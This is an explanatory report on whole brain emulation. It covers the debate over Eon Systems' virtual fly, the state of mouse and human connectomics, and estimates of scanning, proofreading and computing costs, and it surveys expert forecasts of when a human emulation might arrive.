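Eon Systems used this model as the brain of the virtual fly that its chief executive announced as an upload. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in a post quoted by Futurism. The company said it would emulate a mouse brain next and eventually a human one. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* contrasted the work with earlier projects that used machine learning instead of real brain data.

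Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. When the virtual fly touches food or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of these control steering, one sets walking speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons, and about 15,000 more in the nerve cord turn their signals into leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so the body's ready-made routines move the legs, and the team set by hand how strongly brain activity affects the body. The model of the fly's visual system, prominent in the video, had so little effect on behaviour that the company called it "decorative".

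Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Srinivas Turaga, whose group models the fly brain, says in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that Eon has not published enough detail to tell whether its brain model does better than a random network.

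Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with a preprint, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and used trial and error to train a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked even though its brain model came from a worm, so realistic walking is little evidence that the brain model behind it is realistic.

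The preprint's reviewers mostly agreed with it but noted that Brunton's team had not tried a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. One reviewer added that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm circuit might have supplied a useful rhythm. It is also unclear how closely the experiment resembles Eon's, because The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same kind of learning to join brain and body, while Eon describes connections set by hand and walking controllers that were already trained. In both cases, though, most of the skill in walking came from outside the brain model.

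Philip Shiu, who led the original fly study and now heads engineering at Eon, accepted that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. But the critics may slightly underrate the brain model's part in feeding. Shuffled wiring almost never activated MN9, so whether the virtual fly eats when it touches sugar probably does depend on the real connectome. Eon could settle this by putting shuffled wiring into the same body and showing what the fly does.

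Even a successful test would leave much work to do. Real flies groom whichever part of the head was touched, while Eon's simulated fly cleans only its antennae. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) used the adult fly map to study the circuits behind this targeted grooming.

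### The mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. The largest piece mapped in detail by September 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The MICrONS consortium first recorded about 75,000 of its neurons in a living mouse over 14 sessions, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The block contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

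Two American projects aim to map volumes about ten times larger, one in the hippocampus and one in a loop that connects the cortex with deeper regions. They are two of eleven projects in a five-year, $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have disrupted the hippocampus project's funding in early 2025, but the work continued. The other project uses two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 40 to 50 such microscopes.

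Checking the tracing has been an even bigger obstacle than imaging, accounting for more than 95 percent of the total cost by one 2023 estimate. Newer software makes at most about a tenth as many important errors as earlier programs, which could reduce the cost of checking to about that of imaging. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying a different approach, which makes each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins so that software can match pieces of the same cell across gaps. In a small block of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with this method than with single-colour labelling. The method requires using viruses to deliver genes to the living brain.

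Recording the rest of the mouse brain looks much harder than mapping it. Microscopes can follow up to a million neurons near the surface at about two frames a second, but they can't resolve cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres because brain tissue scatters too much light. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron at once. They regard the mouse as the first serious test of whether researchers can work out what neurons do from their structure and molecules.

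Existing mouse models cover only pieces of the brain. Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They inferred the connections from many separate experiments, then adjusted them until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Later experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. In another study, the model's pattern of electrical currents did not match recordings from mice, but changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas improved the match.

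### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, long before anyone had large wiring maps of the mammalian cortex, so it tried to model the cortex without them. Its software placed digital neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of rat cortex and connected them where their branches came close enough together. It then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The final model had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and it reproduced several laboratory experiments in part or in full.

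The method could show only what a typical piece of cortex might look like. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac complained that the model was "realistically connected in the statistical sense" and did not follow the wiring of any real brain. Different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so matching an experiment did not prove that the model produced the activity in the same way as a brain. Some tests used whisker signals, although the model was meant to represent a part of the cortex that doesn't process them.

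The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with about €1 billion over ten years, and ended without emulating the brain of any species. Schons credits the two efforts with useful tools and data, while one reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure. Neither project built a working brain, and more computing power wouldn't have helped, because they had detailed equations for neurons but no map of how the neurons in any actual brain were connected.

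### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

The largest human sample comes from the temporal cortex of a woman who had surgery for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged about a cubic millimetre of it, less than a millionth of a brain, and published the result in 2024. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron they checked, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells.

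Researchers have built models with as many neurons as a whole human brain, but without a map of the connections between individual neurons. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple spiking neurons and used scans of living people to estimate how densely different regions connect. After they tuned the model to brain scans of people looking at pictures, it could predict the viewers' emotional ratings of the pictures to a modest degree. The connections within each region were drawn at random, so the model couldn't contain anyone's memories.

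### Which conditions the models meet

None of these models clearly meets all five conditions that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation.

| Model | Nearly all neurons | Measured wiring | Varied cell types | Point neurons or better | Millisecond timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | No (136 of 302) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Zebrafish eye-control model | No (3 percent) | Yes, in one region | Partly | No | No |
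| Shiu and colleagues' fly | Borderline | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Allen Institute mouse cortex | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue Brain rat cortex | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues' human model | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The fly model comes closest to meeting the definition. Its 127,400 neurons are about 91 percent of those in the FlyWire map, enough for the 90 percent threshold but not the 95 percent one. Cell types are the bigger problem, because the model's neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Eon's version has about 140,000 neurons, which would pass either threshold. The virtual body makes no difference, since none of the five conditions requires one. Shiu, who worked on the fly model, also helped write the definition.

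The feeding and grooming tests also involve reflexes that flies share. The wiring came from one female, who may have learned something during her life, but Shiu and colleagues didn't test whether the model preserved any of that learning.

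## What would it take to scan and run a human brain?

To copy what one person has learned, researchers would need a map of that person's synapses. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion of them, joining 86 billion neurons. Those two numbers are enough to estimate roughly how much data a copy would hold and how much machinery it would take to make and run one.

### From images to a wiring list

The simplest wiring list goes through the neurons one by one and names the target of each synapse. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or just over 36 bits, so the whole list needs

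1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 36.3 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 7.7 × 10^14 bytes

That is about three-quarters of a petabyte. Adding one byte per synapse to record its strength brings the total to 0.94 petabytes. If an emulation also needed the amounts of 20 proteins at every synapse, at one byte each, the total would pass 4 petabytes.

The images would take up about three million times as much storage as the wiring list. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images come to 2.4 × 10^21 bytes. By one estimate, all the digital storage in the world in 2025 could hold only about seven such scans.

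Coarser images would help a lot, since doubling the width of a voxel cuts the data by a factor of eight. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the required resolution at a few tens of nanometres. Compression helps even more. One program shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would bring a human brain down to about 19 exabytes (19,000 petabytes). Scanning the brain over a year would then mean moving about 5 terabits a second. Google has moved data more than 2,000 times faster inside a data centre, so Zanichelli and colleagues don't think data transfer would stop a well-funded project.

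### Electron microscopes

An electron microscope fires a beam of electrons at tissue stained with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. In one design the beam passes through slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. In another it scans the surface of a block, and a diamond knife or an ion beam shaves off a thin layer before the next scan. The images are sharp enough to follow the thinnest fibres. But Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that similar-looking synapses can behave differently, and that an image may not even reveal whether a synapse is active or silent.

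The fastest machines, with 91 beams, can capture 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million, a single machine would need

1.2 × 10^21 voxels ÷ (2 × 10^8 voxels a second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds a year) ≈ 190,000 years

Zanichelli and colleagues cite another estimate, that scanning would take 30,000 microscopes ten years, or 300,000 machine-years. This is what one would expect if the microscopes were slightly slower.

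An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each one lasted five years, scanning a human brain would take 38,000 of them, costing $38 billion to $760 billion in total. The fastest microscopes cost millions each, so the lowest figures are unrealistic. Zanichelli and colleagues also give operating costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would bring the total above $1.6 trillion.

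### Swelling the brain instead

Light microscopes are much cheaper, but they blur together details less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue with a gel like the absorbent material in nappies. Technicians soak the gel into fixed tissue, anchor the tissue's molecules to it and add water. If the gel swells 16-fold in every direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which an ordinary microscope can resolve. A human brain swollen that much would fill nearly 5,000 litres, so technicians would have to cut it up and process the pieces separately.

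In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used a version of this method called LICONN to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopy. It resolved details of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 nanometres in depth. The team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain.

LICONN used a standard microscope that recorded 17 million voxels a second. A faster microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron. A microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution would need about 16,000 years to scan a human brain. Finishing in one year would take about 16,000 of them, which would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at ExA-SPIM's price.

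Nobody has built this combination. A new lens should improve ExA-SPIM's resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which is close to what tracing requires but probably not fine enough. The twelvefold advantage over electron microscopy is also slightly overstated. LICONN's voxels are 2.4 times as large as those in the electron microscope calculation, which accounts for part of it, and the estimate of 16,000 machine-years leaves out the time for repairs and changing samples that electron microscopy's 190,000 includes. No one has tried expansion on anything close to a whole human brain, and uneven swelling or differences between batches could spoil the map.

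Expansion's main advantage is still molecular detail. Fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins, including those that form gap junctions, which electron microscopes often miss. Researchers have imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining it repeatedly. But the tissue must be photographed again after each round of staining, so the cost of a scan depends on how many proteins an emulation needs.

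Kording and colleagues want to train software on tissue in which researchers have measured how the cells respond and then imaged their molecules. Given a new scan, the software would estimate the connection strengths, firing thresholds and response times that a wiring map leaves out, and how uncertain each estimate is. The training data don't exist yet and would have to cover hundreds of types and states of synapse. The team suggests starting with the retina, because its inputs and outputs are well understood, and accepts that the programme will have failed if the method doesn't work there.

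X-rays might eventually be faster than either method because they pass through thick tissue, so less slicing would be needed. Researchers have already resolved individual synapses with X-rays in small samples. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) describes the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue, which show the cell bodies but not the fibres that connect them.

### Correcting the map

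Software that traces neurons can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. Even rare mistakes are a problem, because an axon a millimetre long runs through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software made an average of one mistake per 50,000 images when tracing an axon, nearly two-thirds of such axons would contain at least one error.

*Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the British research foundation Wellcome, estimates that correcting these errors by hand for one mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks down Wellcome's cost estimate: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons, and between $7 billion and $21 billion for proofreading.

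Proofreading a whole human brain by hand is not feasible. Experts needed three and a half hours per neuron for the human cortex sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years.

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, automates much of this work. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments, and a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores how closely each result resembles a real cell. The network has learned to detect the kinds of problems that would make a person suspect a mistake, such as a branch that turns back on itself in an unlikely way. Google's researchers report that PATHFINDER lets proofreaders cover up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

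Schons gives the new rate as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that refers to an hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. This is 27 times less than Wellcome's estimate, rather than 84 times less, which suggests that Google's team started from a more pessimistic baseline. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by 27 gives $260 million to $780 million, still well above the $100 million that Schons thinks mapping a whole mouse brain could cost.

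To reach $100 million, researchers would also need cheaper imaging and probably protein barcodes like those that Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, has tested in mice. E11 Bio's 18 marker proteins give 2^18, or 262,144, possible codes. A human brain would need more codes, but not a unique one for every cell. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, only about 10 million neurons would have the same code as a neuron they share a synapse with, and researchers could tell many of those apart by their positions.

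Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. The best virus that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells, and the code can look different at the far end of an axon than in the cell body. Because the treatment works only in a living brain, anyone copying a brain that wasn't treated before death would have to trace its neurons by shape.

Payne expects barcodes and cheaper microscopes to cut the cost of a mouse connectome at least 100-fold. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne estimate a near-future cost closer to $30 million. These forecasts come from people with a stake in the method, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. Schons also gives a more cautious estimate in the same essay, with the first mouse costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each one after that costing tens of millions.

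Proofreading a human brain would take about 9 million person-years even at PATHFINDER's rate, so it would need much better automation. Other tools are improving. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) found that automation could achieve 90 percent of the merges for 20 percent of the effort. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model, trained on 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains, that matched human accuracy. But a model that matches people on single decisions can still get a neuron wrong, because a long axon can require many decisions in a row. Brown and colleagues still describe proofreading as the slowest step.

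Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions, if software does take over nearly all the proofreading. He multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 because a human brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons. His estimate may be too low, since imaging costs depend largely on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. But the fast expansion microscopes would cost much less than $100 billion, so the price could fall a long way if someone got them to work.

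### The computer that runs it

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two reference models. The simpler one has point neurons like those in the fly model, and each incoming spike produces a signal that rises and then fades. The detailed one divides every neuron into five compartments, so that a branch can respond differently from the cell body, and uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to simulate the ion channels in each compartment.

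The detailed model's synapses also tire with use. Each has a supply of chemical messenger, x, and releases a fraction of it, u, when a spike arrives. The strength of the signal is

A × u × x

where A is the strongest signal the synapse can send. A spike reduces x and raises u, and both drift back afterwards. These changes last seconds at most. Neither model includes the lasting changes that store new memories.

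The detailed model updates everything 10,000 times a second. That takes about 80,000 operations a second for each synapse and 3.5 million for each neuron:

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.5 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

Synapses therefore account for 98 percent of the computation, and the total is still about 1.4 × 10^19. The total depends heavily on the level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30.

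A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, such as the one xAI built in 2024, can theoretically perform about 10^20 operations a second, but only when multiplying large tables of numbers. Training AI consists mostly of this kind of multiplication, but running a brain model involves very little of it. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations a second, so the detailed model would need about 210,000 of these chips.

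Fetching the data would be even harder. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading them all 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 chip can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so keeping up would take nine million of them.

Most of that computation is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average and a synapse changes little between spikes. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. At one spike a second and about 100 operations per spike, updating the synapses takes only 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second. The neurons still need constant updates, which now make up most of the total, but about 5,000 chips could do all the arithmetic.

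Those 5,000 chips could not hold the model, though, because every synapse has to stay in memory even when inactive. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses takes 34,000 chips. Adding the information needed for long-term learning might double that.

If an emulation needs 3 to 5 petabytes of data, holding it would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. People who discuss emulation sometimes quote 10,000 to 40,000 chips for the same amount of data. With these chips, the lower numbers are possible only if programmers store some values less precisely and delete 50 to 90 percent of the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and it might delete some of the person's memories. Using newer chips with more memory is safer. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra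 has 288 gigabytes, so 10,400 to 17,400 of them could hold the same data with every synapse intact.

The number of synapses is also uncertain. A total of 170 trillion is about 2,000 per neuron, but Schons's account of Lu and colleagues' human-scale model implies that the true average is between 3,000 and 6,000. If so, an emulation would need 1.5 to 3 times as much memory.

Chips must also exchange spikes quickly enough. Lu and colleagues' model ran on 14,012 chips at between 1/65 and 1/119 of normal speed. At the slowest speed, five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. According to Schons, the chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. This problem is unlikely to go away by itself, because every two years chips' peak arithmetic speed has tripled while the speed of the connections between them has grown only 1.4-fold.

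### Power

A living brain uses about 20 watts. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so an emulation running on 20,000 of them would use up to 14 megawatts before cooling, or 700,000 times as much as the brain. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work more like neurons and respond mainly to spikes, could narrow the gap. Intel's Hala Point system can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take 75 such systems by number of neurons, but more than 1,300 by number of synapses. Event-driven programs, which update neurons only when spikes arrive, also don't suit every type of model. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, for example, change continuously.

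### Why a living brain is out of reach

All of these scanning methods work on dead tissue, which technicians can slice, stain and divide among thousands of machines. A living brain has to stay whole, warm and supplied with blood, and every known method of imaging it from outside is far too coarse to show individual synapses.

Visible light scatters before it reaches deep brain tissue, and magnetic resonance imaging is far too coarse to resolve synapses. Electron beams penetrate only extremely thin layers, and the sample normally has to be in a vacuum. X-rays pass through the skull easily, but finer detail requires a higher dose, and the experiment that resolved individual synapses used frozen tissue in a special radiation-resistant resin. These limits come from the way light, electrons and magnetic fields interact with tissue, so a better-designed scanner is very unlikely to overcome them.

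Tiny machines inside the brain are harder to rule out. If they worked out the connections themselves and sent only the finished wiring list, they would need to transmit about three-quarters of a petabyte. Over a year, that comes to about 200 megabits a second, an ordinary home internet speed, which weakens the objection that no channel could carry petabytes of data out of a living head.

Identifying the connections would be much harder than transmitting them. To cover 170 trillion synapses in a year, a billion machines would each have to examine one about every three minutes, without damaging the tissue, overheating it or losing track of where they were. The brain would also change during the scan, so the finished map would combine wiring from different months. Zanichelli and colleagues mention "neural dust", tiny implanted sensors, only as a speculative way to record activity in a mouse.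 Nobody has a workable design for machines that could map a living human brain from the inside, although no known law of physics rules them out.

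## When do experts expect human emulation?

Forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125 or later, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they were predicting different achievements. A generic model of a human brain should be easier to build than a faithful copy of one person.

### Surveys of neuroscientists and biostasis practitioners

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists for the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The median answers were 2035, 2045 and 2055 for the worm; 2045, 2065 and 2095 for the mouse; and 2075, 2125 and 2200 for humans. About one in ten respondents thought the chance of anyone ever emulating a human was below 10 percent.

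The 2125 date for human emulation is approximate. Respondents rounded to the nearest year on a list that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so "2125" covers any guess from about 2110 to 2137. They were also asked about a digital brain whose responses nobody could tell apart from the original's, so someone could build a generic human emulation decades earlier without proving them wrong. The answers also don't show how much help from AI the respondents were assuming.

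In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, which means preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. They invited 46 practitioners to fill in a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. They found the practitioners through their own networks and the speakers' list of a biostasis conference. Most respondents did research, and 73 percent had spent more than five years in the field.

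On average, the practitioners gave emulation a 62 percent chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone already preserved by 2025. They gave rebuilding the body with molecular machines 53 percent and repairing its cells 23 percent. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to arrive first, but the questionnaire included no question about when.

For the 62 percent estimate, respondents had to imagine a future in which the technology had matured, if it ever could, and the preservation organisations had survived. Reviving a single person would also count as success. The figure is therefore not the chance that preserved people will wake up as emulations. The median answer to the closest question in the neuroscientists' survey, about emulating a well-preserved animal brain, was 40 percent.

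McKenzie and colleagues say that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists, because doubters rarely join the field and some members' income depends on it. Several of these researchers work for preservation organisations themselves. McKenzie and Kendziorra helped write both surveys, so the two are less independent than they seem.

### Forecasts from emulation researchers

Schons gives the earliest date. On optimistic assumptions, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human emulation would cost less than the $100 billion he estimates for a first human connectome at current equipment prices, so he must expect costs to keep falling.

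Both dates depend on researchers first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, which he thinks could take three to eight years. He also says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would move the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Even that later date is for a generic human brain.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, published an article saying that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". The article adds little independent evidence, because it is about the project Schons led, and Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the project's report. Schons drew on conversations with dozens of experts, but people who work on emulation have reasons to find it promising.

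### Where the date 2064 comes from

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online explainer, gives 2064 as Anders Sandberg's median prediction. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The date comes from a statistical model in Sandberg's 2014 paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, which uses estimates of computing needs from the 2008 roadmap he wrote with Bostrom.

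A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with these steps:

1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs, which sets the computing power required, C.
2. Draw a hardware budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a forecast of computing power per dollar, M(t), by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. The hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C.
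4. Draw a year within the next three decades when serious scanning research begins. Add about ten years, give or take ten, for scanning to work, and a more uncertain period for neuroscientists to learn how to turn scans into models.

The emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In 20 percent of the model's scenarios, computers never became powerful enough for emulation. Of the remaining scenarios, a quarter produced an emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Across all scenarios, 40 percent had an emulation by 2064, and the halfway point falls somewhere between 2064 and 2080. The model assumes that emulation is possible in principle.

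The result depends heavily on the forecast of computing power. An earlier version of the model used different historical data and gave a median of 2059, with computers falling short in 51 percent of scenarios. When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with steady exponential growth, the median moved to 2115, because the steady curve missed the faster progress after 2000. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that the S-shaped curve made computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg described the inputs as his own guesses.

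Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Today's largest data centres probably have enough chips to hold a model with several compartments per neuron. If that level of detail is enough, the date now depends mainly on neuroscience, which Sandberg thought was the hardest part to estimate.

He also warned that emulation might arrive suddenly if neuroscience were the last obstacle. The field could seem stuck for years while computers kept getting cheaper, and whoever then made the breakthrough could afford to run many copies at once. People would have much more warning if computing power were the last obstacle, because they would see emulations of smaller animals first.

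### Public forecasts

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 people gave a median date of November 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. Forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of "yes" on *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), and the same chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI. Anyone can join the site, and forecasters have little reason to update their answers because they will wait decades to learn whether they were right.

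| Forecast | When made | What it covers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | First human emulation, if it ever arrives | Median 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | August to October 2024 | A human emulation that behaves like the original | Median 2125 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | April to June 2025 | Emulation ever able to revive someone preserved by 2025 | Mean 62 percent |
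| Schons | 2026 | First generic human emulation | Late 2040s if things go well |
| Allen Institute | May 2026 | Human emulation | A few decades |
| Metaculus | Ongoing | First full human emulation | Median November 2073 |

### What AI has changed so far

Sandberg and the neuroscientists made their forecasts before Google released PATHFINDER, its software for tracing neurons, in May 2025. The practitioners filled in their questionnaire at about that time. Schons takes the software into account.

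In 2026, Brown and colleagues' model matched human experts on single proofreading decisions. Schons reports that many experts now expect software to soon take over nearly all proofreading.

To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to bring the total cost down to about one cent per neuron. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents, whose neurons are larger and more complex. If PATHFINDER reduced that by the full 80-fold that Schons reports, proofreading would cost $12.50 per neuron, more than a thousand times that one-cent target.

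These tools should shorten the estimates of people who expected a long wait because of the cost of tracing neurons. They should matter much less to people who doubt that researchers can work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Many of the surveyed neuroscientists seem to have had that doubt, since nearly half thought that reading a memory might require recordings of brain activity as well as a static scan.

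Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but not the whole project. Staining and imaging tissue take time however clever the software is, and much laboratory skill comes only from years of practice. Researchers might also discover that they need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few. Suppose that a fraction p of a project is physical work that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest a times faster. A project that would have taken T years then takes

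T × (p + (1 − p) / a)

If half of a 24-year project is physical work, the project would still take 12 years even with infinitely fast AI. The timeline therefore depends heavily on whether money and robots can speed up the physical work.

### How soon after human-level AI?

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* presents the case that they can. Its author agrees with Schons that emulation is decades away without AGI, partly because fewer than 500 people work on it. But superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could trace neurons almost for free and design much better experiments. With about $10 billion of equipment working in parallel, three physical steps would set the minimum time:

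- **Learning how neurons behave and change (3 to 12 months).** Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start. Researchers would need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them. If computer simulations can't replace most of the experiments, they would need three or four batches.
- **Testing the method on a mouse (2 to 4 months).** They would scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. Each correction would take weeks or months.
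- **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks.

The steps mostly have to happen in this order, because a mouse emulation needs the rules, and nobody could rescan a human brain if the first scan missed an important molecule. Together they take 7 to 20 months. The essay gives about six months as the absolute minimum and more than a year as a realistic estimate. A careful team might also test the method on monkeys first.

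The schedule looks tight in several places, including imaging. Imaging a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. At the prices given in the essay, they would cost $8 billion to $24 billion. Nobody has built one yet, and factories would have to produce them all during the earlier steps.

Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to learn the rules, either. For each measurement, researchers would grow a neuron, stimulate it and then destroy it to read its molecular state. According to the essay, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

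Long-term behaviour would be especially hard to check. Drugs, stress, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people learn, so small errors in an emulation's learning rules could gradually change the emulated person's character. An emulation might run at up to five times normal speed. At that speed, testing a year of its life would take about ten weeks. If the emulation failed, the team would have to correct the rules and start again.

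All of this makes one year look more like a lower limit than a likely result, and that year is counted from the arrival of superintelligent AI, which might come some time after AGI. Human emulation seems possible a few years after AGI if AI improves quickly and somebody pays for a crash programme.

Turning this into dates also requires a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. If those leaders are right, a human emulation might be technically possible in the early 2030s.

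In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. According to the essay, forecasts for AGI and for emulation have essentially no overlap, but Schons thinks the first human emulation could also arrive around 2047 if things go well. The essay's claim is much more likely to hold if AGI comes in the next decade, and AGI forecasts have been moving earlier.

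Metaculus forecasters doubt that emulation would follow so quickly. When will_aldred (2024) asked on the site, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 76 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent. The essay estimates how fast emulation could happen, not how likely anyone is to pay for it, so the forecast doesn't contradict it. But 1 percent seems too low, given the chance that AGI leads to superintelligence within a year or two and someone then decides to pay for emulation.

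## Would an emulation be conscious, and would it be the same person?

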